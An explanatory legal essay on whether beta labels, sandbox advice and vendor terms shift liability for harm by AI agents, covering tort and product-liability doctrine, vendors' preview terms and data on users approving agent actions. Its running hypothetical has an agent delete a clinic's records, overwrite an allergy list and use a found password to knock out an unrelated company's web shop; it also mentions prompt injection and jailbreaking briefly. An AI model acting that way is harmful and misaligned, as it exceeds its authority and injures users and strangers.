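# Do beta labels and usage warnings shift responsibility for harm done by AI agents?

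## How the law divides responsibility for harm from a product

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions, such as running commands or sending messages, with little step-by-step human approval. Companies often release agents under a preview label, a notice such as "beta", "research preview" or "experimental" that the software is unfinished. The label usually comes with usage warnings, and a common one advises people to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the agent can reach or damage. Whether these labels and warnings shift responsibility away from the company depends mostly on rules that judges developed long before agents existed, in cases about tires, machines and a pole across a road.

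A hypothetical medical clinic uses a coding agent to tidy its files. The agent is a research preview and comes with instructions to run it in a sandbox. The office manager, short of time, runs it on the clinic's main server. The agent deletes a year of billing records. It also overwrites a patient's allergy list, and a doctor then prescribes a drug that puts the patient in hospital. The agent also finds a stored password, logs in to an unrelated company's network and takes down that company's web shop.

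The law treats these victims differently. The clinic is the user. It set the agent to work and accepted the terms of the developer, the company that made the agent. The patient is the clinic's customer and has probably never heard of the developer. The owner of the web shop is a stranger who never saw a warning. If a software firm had built the agent into a records service and sold that service to the clinic, the firm would be the deployer and another possible defendant.

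### Contract and tort

Contract law enforces promises between the people who made them. The clinic probably agreed to a disclaimer, a term in which the seller denies making promises about quality or being responsible for loss. It probably also agreed to a liability cap, which limits the amount a party must pay, often to recent fees. Courts generally enforce such terms between businesses, with exceptions for fraud, for terms a judge finds grossly one-sided and, in many states, for gross negligence.

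Neither the patient nor the shop owner accepted the terms, and two parties cannot sign away a third party's rights. The terms may still determine who ultimately pays if they include an indemnity, which is a promise by the clinic to repay the developer for claims that others bring. But even with an indemnity, the patient can still bring a claim against the developer, and the developer can recover only what the clinic is able to pay.

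Tort law imposes duties on people whether or not they have agreed to them. In a negligence claim, the basic tort claim, the victim must show that the defendant owed a duty to take reasonable care, broke it, and so caused a loss of a kind that the law compensates. Following a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, American judges sometimes reason that a careful person takes a precaution if its burden B is smaller than the probability P of the harm multiplied by the size L of the loss, or B < P × L. Suppose one in a thousand installations without a sandbox ends in a loss of $50,000. The expected loss is $50 per installation, so under this test a developer that could prevent it with a default setting costing $5 per installation would be careless to leave the setting out.

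### Defective products, and what a warning can cure

Product liability law makes producers pay for harm caused by defective products. Its best-known summary is the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and professors. A Restatement is not a statute. It has legal force only where a state's courts adopt it, and they often depart from its details. *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)* (Steenson, 1998) found Minnesota's law largely similar to the Restatement, but noted that the state's supreme court had not required victims to prove that a feasible alternative design existed.

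Section 2 of the Restatement recognizes three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a crack in one bottle out of thousands. The maker is strictly liable for it, meaning liable even after taking all possible care. Software seldom has this kind of defect because its copies are identical. A product has a design defect when "a reasonable alternative design" would have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks and the omission of that design leaves the product "not reasonably safe". The third kind, failure to warn, applies the same test to missing or inadequate instructions or warnings. Steenson stresses that design and warning claims rest on negligence ideas even where courts still use the language of strict liability. Arguments about an agent will therefore mostly concern how a reasonable developer would have designed it and what instructions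 or warnings they would have written.

Comment l to section 2 of the Third Restatement requires a safer design, where the maker can reasonably implement it, instead of a warning that leaves a significant part of the risk in place. The comment's reasons are that warnings may not reach users, and that users may be inattentive or have little motivation to comply. It concludes that "Warnings are not, however, a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design." This rejects the rule in the previous Restatement, of 1965, where comment j to section 402A let a seller assume that people would read and heed a warning. Under that earlier rule, a product that was safe for anyone who followed the warning was not defective, so the clinic would have no design claim.

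The Texas Supreme Court applied that rule in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). Roberto Martinez was mounting a 16-inch tire on a 16.5-inch rim when the tire exploded. A label on the tire, with a picture of a worker flying through the air, warned against this and listed further precautions, all of which Martinez ignored. He believed that the rim was a 16-inch one, and his employer had given him no working tire-mounting machine. He argued that the tire needed a stronger bead, the wire-reinforced edge that grips the rim, and did not claim that the warning was inadequate. Goodrich's competitors had adopted such a bead by the early 1980s, and Goodrich did so in 1991, a year after it made his tire. The jury put the whole responsibility on Goodrich and set actual damages at $5.5 million, and the court upheld the finding of a design defect.

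In that decision, the Texas Supreme Court still treated warnings as one factor for the jury to weigh, and it required an alternative design that would not destroy the product's usefulness or create an equal or greater danger. The dissenting justices would have ruled that such a clear warning made the tire reasonably safe as a matter of law, and they noted how few accidents had been reported with tires that carried the label. Even under Comment l, an adequate warning is normally enough where no safer design is reasonably available. FindLaw describes a case in which an appeals court in Washington, D.C., also held a manufacturer liable despite a warning, upholding an award of $16.7 million against the maker of a machine that bore a sign to keep ten feet away.

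So the clinic would ask why the agent did not start in a sandbox, or at least ask for confirmation before a mass deletion. The developer would reply that an agent cannot tidy files it has no access to. But if the developer could feasibly have made a sandbox the default, with a simple way to grant access to chosen folders, its advice to set one up by hand looks like the label on the tire, a warning given in place of a safer design.

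Under Section 18 of the Restatement, contractual disclaimers, limitations and waivers do not bar or reduce an otherwise valid product liability claim for harm to persons from a new product. A clinic employee who clicked "accept" and later suffered a physical injury would keep the claim, as would the patient, who never accepted the terms. The rule covers only injury to people, so it does not apply to most of the harm coding agents cause, which is loss of data and money.

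### The victim's own carelessness

In *Butterfield v. Forrester*, an English case of 1809, a man repairing his house had put a pole across part of a road in Derby. Butterfield left a pub at dusk, riding fast, and was hurt when he hit the pole, although there was enough light to see it from a hundred yards away. The court refused him damages because he had not taken ordinary care for himself, even though the man who put the pole there was at fault. Under this rule, called contributory negligence, a victim whose own carelessness contributed to the harm recovers nothing, even if the defendant was far more careless.

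Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and Washington, D.C., still apply contributory negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Contributory Negligence and Apportionment of Fault*, which adds that the defense typically fails against gross negligence and generally does not apply to strict liability. It can still bar some product claims. Alabama's product doctrine, which its supreme court created in 1976, is based on the maker's fault, and Allen's *The Limited Scope of Contributory Negligence in AEMLD Crashworthiness Cases* lists contributory negligence among the defenses, along with assumption of risk and misuse. North Carolina and Virginia have declined to adopt strict liability in tort for products, so a victim there often has to sue for negligence and can recover nothing if their own carelessness contributed to the harm. In those states, a developer could defeat the clinic's whole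 tort claim by proving that skipping the sandbox was careless and contributed to the loss. The patient and the shop owner were not careless, and the clinic's carelessness is not ordinarily attributed to them.

Most states have replaced the bar with comparative fault, which divides a loss according to each party's percentage of fault. Under the pure version, a victim who is 90 percent at fault can still recover 10 percent of the loss. Under modified versions, a victim recovers nothing if their share of fault reaches a threshold, which is 50 percent in some states and just above 50 percent in others. The table applies the rules to a $100,000 negligence claim and uses the law firm White and Williams's classification of comparative-fault states.

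| Rule | Example | Victim 30% at fault | Victim 50% at fault | Victim 60% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | Alabama | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Modified, recovery up to 49% fault | Colorado | $70,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Modified, recovery up to 50% fault | Delaware | $70,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Pure comparative fault | California | $70,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 |

Connecticut uses the 50 percent version of comparative fault for negligence and the pure version for product liability. A user there who was 60 percent at fault for an accident would recover nothing on a negligence claim but 40 percent of the damages on a product liability claim.

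Assumption of risk is a separate defense, though many states now consider it when assigning percentages of fault. It requires that the victim knew of the particular danger and chose to face it, whereas contributory negligence requires only that a careful person would have acted differently. A notice that reads "Beta software may contain errors" is weak evidence that the office manager knew the agent might overwrite medical records. A screen that warned of that danger, and that the manager had to click away, would be much stronger evidence.

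Developers may also argue that the user misused the product, but a maker has to allow for mistakes it can foresee. An express instruction to use a sandbox is evidence that the developer expected some users to go without one. According to Lawfare, some courts have applied product liability to social media platforms, or faulted them for leaving out safety features, even though users played a part in the harm. Stegmaier and Alexander (2026), writing for the business-oriented Washington Legal Foundation, call assumption of risk and contributory negligence good "book" arguments that are risky to make to a jury against grieving parents. The risk would be smaller against a firm that lost its billing records, because jurors would have less sympathy for it.

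### Financial loss, and more than one wrongdoer

Under the economic loss rule, purely financial loss from a product is usually recoverable only in contract, which keeps much of this litigation out of tort. The rule does not cover injury to a person or damage to property other than the product itself. It does cover the clinic's lost revenue, so the clinic has to rely on its contract, which includes a disclaimer and a cap. The result may be harsher for the shop owner, who has no contract to sue under. The rule's limits vary by state. According to Steenson, Minnesota's supreme court held in 1997 that purchasers of goods may sue for economic damage, while other parties must show physical injury. Deleted data is hard to classify under the rule because it is neither a physical object nor simply a sum of money.

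When several parties are at fault, states also differ on who bears the risk that one of them cannot pay. Suppose a jury awards the patient $1 million and finds the clinic 70 percent at fault and the developer 30 percent. Under joint and several liability, the patient may collect the full $1 million from the developer, which may then seek $700,000 from the clinic as contribution. Under liability by share, the developer owes only $300,000, and if the clinic is bankrupt, the patient does not receive the rest.

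An ignored usage warning therefore helps a developer more in a state with liability by share. It may lead the jury to raise the clinic's percentage of responsibility, and every added point reduces what the developer must pay. A warning the patient never saw does not show that the patient was careless, but it can still reduce the patient's recovery, mainly in this way.

### Whether software is a product

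The product rules above apply only to products. The Third Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property that a business distributes for use or consumption. It also includes other things, such as electricity, when they are distributed and used in a sufficiently similar way. Older rulings excluded software. Berbari and Laws cite a Kentucky federal court that in 2000 refused to treat the ideas and expressive content of video games as products, and a New York federal court that in 2018 classed Amazon's website as a service. Stegmaier and Alexander write that contract law governed consumers' disputes over software almost exclusively for nearly fifty years, but that this is changing.

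Suits against social media companies did much to change how courts decide whether software is a product. In October 2023 a California state court held that the platforms were not products but allowed negligence claims to proceed. That year a federal court in California examined each allegedly defective function separately instead of giving one answer for a whole platform. Bexis (2023), a defense-side blogger, objects that neither the reasoning nor the result matches any state's law. Bexis (2025) describes a broader approach, in which courts consider the app as a whole. In *T.V. v. Grindr* (2024), a recommendation to a Florida federal court treated a dating app as a product because of how the company had designed, mass-marketed and monetized it. The parties ended the case before the judge adopted that view.

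*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) raised the question of whether a generative AI app is a product. A mother sued in federal court in Florida after her son, who had been using the company's chatbot app, Character.AI, killed himself. The defendants argued that the app was a service. In May the judge held that it was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included the lack of age checks and the programming of characters to imitate human mannerisms. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*, draw attention to the ruling on duty. The complaint alleged that the defendants knew of the risks, partly because they had released the product prematurely, and the judge found that releasing it anyway created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to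 control. On this reasoning, an early release can help establish a duty of care.

The same order let claims proceed against Google, which allegedly supplied technology for the app and took a substantial part in integrating that technology. A developer whose model is built into a deployer's service could face the same theory of liability. The order also relied on a Florida trial court's 2022 ruling about Lyft, the ride-hailing company. A Lyft driver had hit the victim, who blamed the app for distracting the driver, and the court treated the app as a product for that claim. Florida had extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders in 1976, so the victim did not need a contract with the app's maker.

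The judge in *Garcia* decided only that the claims could go forward, and in July 2025 refused to open the way to an immediate appeal. Later developments have not settled the matter. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as the National Law Review reports. The order grouped the cases for efficiency and decided nothing about their merits, so McWaters and Stubblefield read too much into the proceeding's title, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), when they take it as a further sign that courts are willing to accept product claims. In April a federal judge declined to pause another death suit against OpenAI, but according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), the ruling depended on what parallel state cases would resolve. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable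 For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI is still arguing, in a Florida federal court, that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product.

Free speech is the other open issue. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that the First Amendment protects what chatbots write, which would defeat most tort claims over it. The judge in *Garcia* was not prepared to say so at that stage. Deleting a file conveys no idea, so both this defense and the distinction *Garcia* drew between an app and its expressions should be smaller obstacles for people harmed by agents than for people harmed by chatbots.

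A victim can also sue for negligence, which does not require showing that software is a product. In March 2026, a jury found the companies behind Instagram and YouTube negligent in the design and operation of their platforms. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026) observe in *Product Liability and Safety 2026* that courts increasingly ask whether a particular feature works like a conventional product component or safety mechanism, which lets plaintiffs proceed without proving that software in general is a product.

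### Where a label could matter

Under these rules, a preview label or usage warning could change the outcome of a case on four issues: the contract, the adequacy of the warning, the victim's fault and punitive damages.

In contract law, the beta label supports the seller's disclaimer, because a buyer who knowingly took unfinished software has trouble arguing that the seller promised finished quality. Apart from any indemnity, this helps the seller only against the clinic.

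Whether a warning is adequate depends largely on its content. "Research preview" indicates that the software is unfinished but not what may go wrong. Advice to use a sandbox comes closer to an adequate warning, especially if it includes the reason. Under the Florida law that *Garcia* applied, a victim who did not read the warning cannot win a failure-to-warn claim, because better wording would have made no difference. The victim can still pursue a design claim, which does not depend on what anyone read.

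Ignoring the sandbox advice hurts the user most when the user is the victim. Because of its own fault, the clinic may lose a percentage of its damages or, in a few jurisdictions, all of them. If the patient or the shop owner sues, the developer can use the advice only to argue that the clinic was at fault.

Punitive damages go beyond the victim's loss to punish the defendant, and states generally reserve them for gross negligence or worse. A warning is evidence that the developer made some effort on safety, but also that it knew of the danger when it released the agent. The jury in Martinez added $11.5 million in punitive damages after hearing that B.F. Goodrich's own testing department had known of the explosions by 1976, but a court of appeals struck out that award for lack of evidence of gross negligence. Ulmer and colleagues expect plaintiffs in AI cases to tell jurors that a company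 chose "speed to market over safety", and they think disclaimers lose their practical force well before the verdict. Their scenarios are hypothetical and written as advice to companies, so they don't show how often courts actually award punitive damages.

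## What vendors' terms say about preview agents

The clinic accepted its developer's terms before the agent deleted anything, so its contract claim depends largely on those terms. The big AI vendors' terms differ in wording and dollar amounts but are mostly the same in substance. Much of that substance also applies to their finished products, so a preview label removes less of a customer's protection than the customer might expect.

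### What a customer loses with a preview

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, its contract with businesses, provide even finished services "as is", with no promise that they are accurate or error-free. Anthropic limits its liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and excludes some losses entirely, including lost revenue and lost data. For a beta or preview, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* lower the limit to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less.

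The lower limit matters mainly to large customers. For a hospital group that pays $600,000 a year, the limit falls from $600,000 to $1,000. For a clinic that pays $900 a year, the limit is $900 either way. The clinic may not recover even $900, because Anthropic excludes losses such as deleted records and missed billings.

OpenAI removes more protections from customers who use betas. In its May 2025 services agreement for businesses, it promises that finished services will broadly match their documentation and accepts liability up to 12 months' payments. For beta services, it accepts no liability and tells customers to "use at your own risk". It also says betas have not gone through the same security measures and auditing. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, records the same clause in a text dated January 2026 (*No liability for Beta Services*, 2026). In its *Service terms*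 (2026), updated in November, OpenAI also withdraws any promise that a customer's content "will be secure or not lost or damaged" in a beta.

Google Cloud applies the same terms to anything it labels early access, alpha, beta, preview or experimental. The customer gets no warranty, indemnity or uptime commitment, and normally no technical support. Google's liability is limited to $25,000 or the ordinary cap in the customer's agreement, whichever is lower, but any exceptions in that agreement for fraud, or for death and injury caused by negligence, still apply. Unless Google states otherwise in writing, customers should not use previews to process personal data, which would rule out the clinic's patient files.

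Microsoft provides previews "with all faults" and excludes them from its limited warranties. Its supplemental terms for previews on Azure, its cloud platform, set no separate cap on liability. In those terms, Microsoft describes previews of generative AI features as not intended for production, meaning live business use. It forbids production use of its early-access previews and excludes those previews from its promise to defend customers against copyright claims.

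OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and direct through messaging apps. It has no finished version with better terms. It is released under the widely used MIT License, under which the software comes "as is" and its authors accept no liability.

| Vendor | What a preview lacks | Limit on liability for a preview | Responsibility for what the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
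| Anthropic | Warranty, indemnity | $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is lower | Customer answers for all activity under its account |
| OpenAI | Warranty, indemnity, assured support | No liability accepted | User answers for the agent's actions |
| Google Cloud | Warranty, indemnity, uptime commitment, usually support | $25,000 or the agreement's cap, whichever is lower | User "solely responsible" in the terms for its coding agent |
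| Microsoft | Warranty, uptime commitment | No separate cap in the Azure preview terms | Customer must take appropriate safety measures |
| OpenClaw | Warranty | No liability accepted | Not addressed in the license |

A preview lacks the indemnity that finished services get, but that indemnity would not help with most accidents. Anthropic and OpenAI promise to cover claims that a finished service infringes someone's intellectual property. Neither promise would apply if the patient or the owner of the web shop sued the clinic, even if the agent were no longer in preview.

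### Who answers for the agent's actions

Vendors have begun to write clauses specifically for agents, and these usually apply whether or not the product is a preview. OpenAI's clauses, which ConductAtlas recorded on September 30, 2026, cover "dots", its name for its autonomous agents, and related features. They make the user responsible for the actions an agent takes on the user's behalf, for any purchases, and for "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". Google's terms for Antigravity, a coding agent, make the user "solely responsible" for what the agent does, for deciding which data and systems it may reach, and for supervising it in production.

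PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'* collects stronger examples. PromptArmor sells alerts about changes in vendors' terms, so it has a reason to pick alarming ones, but it quotes the clauses. Docker, whose containers many programmers use as sandboxes, disclaims liability for anything an AI agent does, "regardless of whether such actions were authorized, anticipated, or foreseeable". Customers must also defend Docker against third-party claims over an agent's actions. PromptArmor considers the terms of Splunk, a data-analysis company, milder because Splunk appears to remain liable for defects in its AI features and for its own gross negligence or misconduct.

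The bank Chase did not supply the agent, but its terms hold customers responsible for any agent they let into their accounts, even if the agent "exceeds the authority you gave it". The law often gives more protection to people who act through a human agent. An employer, for example, is not normally bound by a deal that an employee had no authority to make, unless the employer led the other side to think otherwise. Under Chase's clause, customers cannot argue that the agent lacked authority. If a clinic's agent made an unwanted transfer, the clinic's contracts with the bank and the agent's developer could therefore both assign it the loss. A consumer might be better protected, because federal law on electronic payments gives consumers rights that a bank cannot make them waive, but it is unclear how that law treats software that had the customer's permission to log in.

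Indemnities can also require customers to pay for third parties' claims. Anthropic's customers must indemnify it against third-party claims related to data they supplied, or to use that violates its usage policy or service-specific terms, except to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own willful misconduct or breach of law. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI's customers must also cover claims related to any application they build on its services, which would include most deployers' products. In both contracts, the liability cap does not apply to indemnities, so a deployer could owe OpenAI an unlimited amount over a beta agent while OpenAI owed the deployer nothing.

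A vendor can more easily argue that a customer broke the contract by using a beta in production if its terms ban production use. An older version of Anthropic's beta clause stated that betas "are not suitable for production use", but the current clause states only that they "may not be suitable". Under the current wording, Anthropic would struggle to argue that the clinic broke the contract just by running a beta on its live server.

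### From sandbox advice to built-in sandboxes

In October 2024, Anthropic released a beta feature called computer use, which let its model Claude operate a computer by looking at screenshots, moving the cursor and typing. The documentation contained some of the first detailed sandbox advice for an agent. Anthropic advised developers to run the feature in a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) or a container, with as few privileges as possible. It also advised them to keep login details away from the model, limit internet access to a list of approved sites and have a person confirm consequential actions. Anthropic gave these precautions because text on a web page or in an image could override the user's instructions.

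Anthropic has since built some of that isolation into its products. In October 2025 it added a sandbox to its coding agent, Claude Code, that users could switch on to restrict which files and network addresses the agent's commands could reach. Cowork, an agent for office work that Anthropic released as a research preview in January 2026, runs commands in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Cowork can still change or delete files in the folders that the user shares with it. The clinic wanted its billing records folder tidied, so it would have shared that folder with the agent. A sandbox of this kind would therefore have protected the web shop better than the records.

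Other developers chose different defaults. OpenAI shipped its coding agent Codex with a sandbox on and network access off. Google's *Environments in managed agents* describes a preview agent that developers can start in a fresh sandbox with a single setting. But DeepakNess notes in *Antigravity's new Terminal Sandboxing is here* that when Google added a sandbox for terminal commands to Antigravity, it left the feature off by default. OpenClaw's documentation in early 2026 described an optional sandbox, but by default the agent ran its owner's commands directly on the machine. The documentation also advised owners to restrict who could message the agent and which tools it could use, and acknowledged that no setup was perfectly secure.

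Microsoft's advice is more general. It warns that preview models may behave unexpectedly and may be easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safety rules). It tells customers to read each model's documentation and add suitable safeguards.

These differences matter more for a design claim than for a contract claim. When one vendor ships an agent with a working sandbox, that is evidence that a competitor could have done so too. Other makers' stronger tire beads were the same kind of evidence in Martinez's case.

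### Whether an "as is" disclaimer holds

The main American rules on disclaimers are in Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales of goods that every state except Louisiana has adopted. Courts have often treated packaged software as goods. An agent that runs partly on the vendor's servers is harder to classify, and a court may treat it as a service and apply general contract law. Judges often borrow the Code's reasoning even then, so it is a good guide either way.

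A business that regularly sells a kind of goods automatically promises that they are fit for their ordinary purpose, a promise called the implied warranty of merchantability. Section 2-316 lets the seller exclude this warranty in writing if the text mentions merchantability and is conspicuous, meaning that a reasonable person ought to notice it. Phrases such as "as is" or "with all faults" also exclude it, "unless the circumstances indicate otherwise", but many courts require these to be conspicuous too.

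Disclaimers often appear in capital letters so that readers will notice them. Google Cloud prints its preview disclaimer this way. Anthropic and OpenAI put their beta clauses in ordinary type, but their main business agreements each contain a general disclaimer in capitals. A business customer would have little chance of defeating these disclaimers by arguing that they were hard to notice.

Specific promises are harder to disclaim. Under section 2-316, a disclaimer of all promises has no effect against an express promise if a court cannot reasonably reconcile the two. If the developer's product page said that the agent always asks before deleting files, the clinic could rely on that promise despite the words "as is". The developer would reply that the signed terms are the whole agreement and exclude the product page. The outcome might depend on whether the promise also appeared in documentation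 that the contract incorporates. OpenAI's 2025 promise that finished services will match their documentation would help a customer here, but it does not cover betas.

### Whether a liability cap holds

Section 2-719 of the Code lets the parties limit remedies, for instance to a refund or repair. If a limited remedy "fails of its essential purpose" because events have left it worthless, the buyer can use the Code's ordinary remedies. Sellers may also exclude consequential damages, which cover losses that follow from a defect, such as missed revenue, unless the exclusion is unconscionable. An exclusion is presumed unconscionable when consumer goods injure a person, but not when the loss is commercial.

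*M.A. Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corp.* (Washington Supreme Court, 2000) shows how far these rules can protect a vendor. Mortenson, a construction contractor, bought Timberline's program for preparing bids and used it in December 1993 to bid for work on a Seattle hospital. The program repeatedly showed an error message that day, but Mortenson submitted the bid anyway. After winning the contract, it discovered that its bid was about $1.95 million lower than it had intended.

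Timberline knew of the bug and had sent a corrected version to some of the other customers who had run into it, but not to Mortenson. The license, printed on the disk packaging and in the manuals, limited Timberline's liability to the license fee. Mortenson argued that its purchase order was the contract and that it had never agreed to the license. The court held that the license was part of the contract and that Mortenson had accepted it by using the program. It also rejected the argument that the limit was unconscionable, because Mortenson was a business, the terms were easy to find, and such limits were common in the software trade. A dissenting justice would have held that the parties had made their contract before Mortenson saw the license.

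Timberline had sold the program as finished software, with no beta label. A developer that openly calls its agent unfinished would be in an even better position on the same facts, because the customer could hardly claim surprise. In *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print*, the Cambridge researcher Mark Khater tells Barry that he expects courts to focus on what the provider knew about its system's limitations and when. In *Mortenson*, however, the vendor's knowledge was not enough to defeat the cap. Khater's other argument applies better to agents. He argues that vendors designed their disclaimers for tools whose operators control the output, whereas an agent acts without that control. Mortenson's staff at least had a figure and an error message in front of them before they sent the bid.

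Knowledge matters more when it supports a claim of fraud or, in many states, gross negligence. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal Corp.* (1992), New York's highest court held that a fire-alarm monitoring company could not use its contract to limit its liability if a jury found it grossly negligent. The rule covered both clauses that deny all liability and those that limit damages to a nominal sum. By that reasoning, a $1,000 limit on a loss of several million dollars would protect a grossly negligent vendor no better than OpenAI's refusal of any liability. California law, which governs Anthropic's contracts with most customers outside Europe, also restricts such clauses. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's supreme court held that a contract can limit damages for an ordinary breach of contract but not for willful injury.

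Gross negligence is hard to prove. California courts describe it as a lack of even scant care or an extreme departure from what a careful person would do. Advising users to run the agent in a sandbox is some care, so it helps the developer defend against such a claim, even if a default sandbox would have been much better. The advice would help less if the developer had received repeated reports of deleted files and changed nothing.

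The other main way to avoid such terms is to show that they are unconscionable. Courts usually look for both an unfair bargaining process and an unreasonably one-sided term, and businesses seldom persuade them. A California farming company did in *A & M Produce Co. v. FMC Corp.* (1982). It had bought a tomato-sorting machine that worked too slowly to save its crop. The appeals court refused to enforce either the disclaimer of warranties or the exclusion of consequential damages, because the company had little bargaining power and could not have judged the machine's capacity itself. The clinic is more like the farming company than like Mortenson, because it could not negotiate standard online terms and had no way of testing how often the agent deletes files. But the developer had told the clinic that the agent was unfinished, whereas FMC was selling an ordinary machine.

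Consumers have more protection. Some states, including Massachusetts and Maryland, restrict or forbid disclaimers of implied warranties in sales of consumer goods, though an online agent may not count as goods. Vendors also have separate terms for individuals. Anthropic's *Trust & Compliance Center* lists those for people who use Claude Code or Cowork through personal plans, and ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability* describes a cap in OpenAI's consumer terms based on 12 months' payments or $100. If an agent deletes a family's photographs, the family can't use the presumption against limits for personal injury and has to rely on unconscionability or state consumer law. Some American bills would void such clauses.

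Courts will probably issue few public rulings that settle how these rules apply to agents. Barry notes that courts have not yet tested the AI vendors' terms against specific facts. One reason may be that Anthropic and OpenAI require business customers to take disputes to private arbitration. Customers with enough purchasing power can negotiate better terms, and Khater suggests that they ask vendors to accept a duty to disclose known problems. According to Barry, most large financial institutions have that power but do not use it.

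### When a preview lasts for months and costs money

Companies have long kept popular products in beta. Gmail carried the label from 2004 to 2009, although Google had been selling it to businesses as part of a paid package since 2007. AI vendors now do something similar with previews. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* forbid commercial and production use but exempt a long list of products on its agent platform. The list includes a general category called "Paid Generative AI Preview Products" and the model Gemini 3 Pro, which was already on it in April 2026. Microsoft may charge for the computing capacity customers use in previews of Fabric, its data-analysis platform, and these previews include AI agents. The document that allows this charge also describes previews of generative AI features as not intended for production.

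American contract law has no separate category for beta products, and no general rule ends a preview after a certain time or once the vendor charges for it. The label has whatever effect the contract gives it, which depends largely on how the contract defines a preview. Google Cloud defines its previews mainly by their label, so a customer has little room to argue that a product labelled a preview is not one. Anthropic's clause covers services in "trial form" that it provides "on a temporary basis", and OpenAI offers betas "to allow testing and evaluation". If a vendor had charged a customer for an agent for 18 months and encouraged its use in daily business, the customer could argue that the agent no longer fitted either description and that the ordinary terms applied.

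Judges often read an unclear term against the party that wrote it, which would help this customer. But Anthropic's terms include a clause, meant to prevent this, that treats neither side as the drafter. Even if the customer won, the gain would be modest, because the cap would be the ordinary 12 months' fees instead of $1,000 and lost data and revenue would still be excluded. The gain would be larger against OpenAI, which would go from having no liability to having liability up to a cap, with an exception for gross negligence.

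Price and marketing could also weaken the disclaimer itself. An official comment to the Code treats price as a good indication of the quality a seller has promised, and "as is" excludes implied warranties unless the circumstances indicate otherwise. A buyer therefore has a better case if the vendor charged full price for the agent and advertised it as ready for business than if the agent was a free test version. But these arguments are weak against a disclaimer that names merchantability in capital letters, because that wording is effective with or without a preview label.

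A vendor can also include preview components in a finished product. In May 2026 Google Cloud clarified that including a preview component in a finished service does not cancel Google's commitments for that service that are unrelated to the component. If the clinic's records service were finished but the model inside it were a preview, those commitments would still apply to the service, while the preview terms would apply to the model. In a dispute over the deleted files, the first question would then be which part had failed.

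## Whether users read warnings and follow sandbox advice

The terms bind the clinic even if nobody there read them, but a usage warning can prevent an accident only if somebody notices it and acts on it. A maker has to allow for mistakes it can foresee, so the developer's defense depends partly on how users behave. Software can report what users click, so an agent's developer can often see them ignore warnings, which a tire maker seldom could. Anthropic has published several measurements of user behavior in Claude Code.

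### Permission requests

Until August 2026, Claude Code's default was to ask for permission before it changed a file or ran most commands. Each request is partly a warning, since it names a specific action while the user can still stop it. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93 percent of requests. By August, the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

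Most requests probably concern harmless routine commands that a careful user would approve too, so such a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests they read some screens. But users may have more reason to reject a plan than a command, because a plan can be a poor idea without being dangerous.

An experiment that Anthropic describes in the same article comes closer to measuring attention. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent once a tester had seen 50 or more requests. This loss of attention is often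 called approval fatigue.

The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and none of their own files were at stake. The clinic's office manager might have been more careful with real billing records. Anthropic was also arguing for auto mode, which replaces most approval requests with an automated check and blocked 89 percent of the same commands. But even if real users missed dangerous commands only half as often as the testers did, they would still approve more than four in ten, so the conclusion would hold.

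Users also check fewer actions as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked this in all interactive use of Claude Code by people who signed up after September 19, 2025. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users still supervised the agent, interrupting it in about 9 percent of work steps compared with 5 percent for new users, but they stepped in when something went wrong instead of checking each action beforehand. Interrupting at that point is little help if the agent has already deleted a file that has no backup.

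Part of this rise may reflect people changing a default setting they never liked, and people who run 750 sessions within five months are hardly typical. But 25 percent of interactive sessions started with permission checks off, by Anthropic's count in August 2026.

Those figures all come from one company and one product. Two surveys by outside researchers are consistent with them, though both rely on self-reports. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 programmers who use coding agents and found that 64 percent often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Among programmers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, the share was still 61 percent. Those who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm were less careful than the rest about six of the seven kinds of action.

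Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make programmers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. They did not aim for a representative sample, and they discarded nearly two-thirds of the submissions, mostly because people had answered too fast. Even so, the finding should worry a developer whose main precaution is a page explaining the risks.

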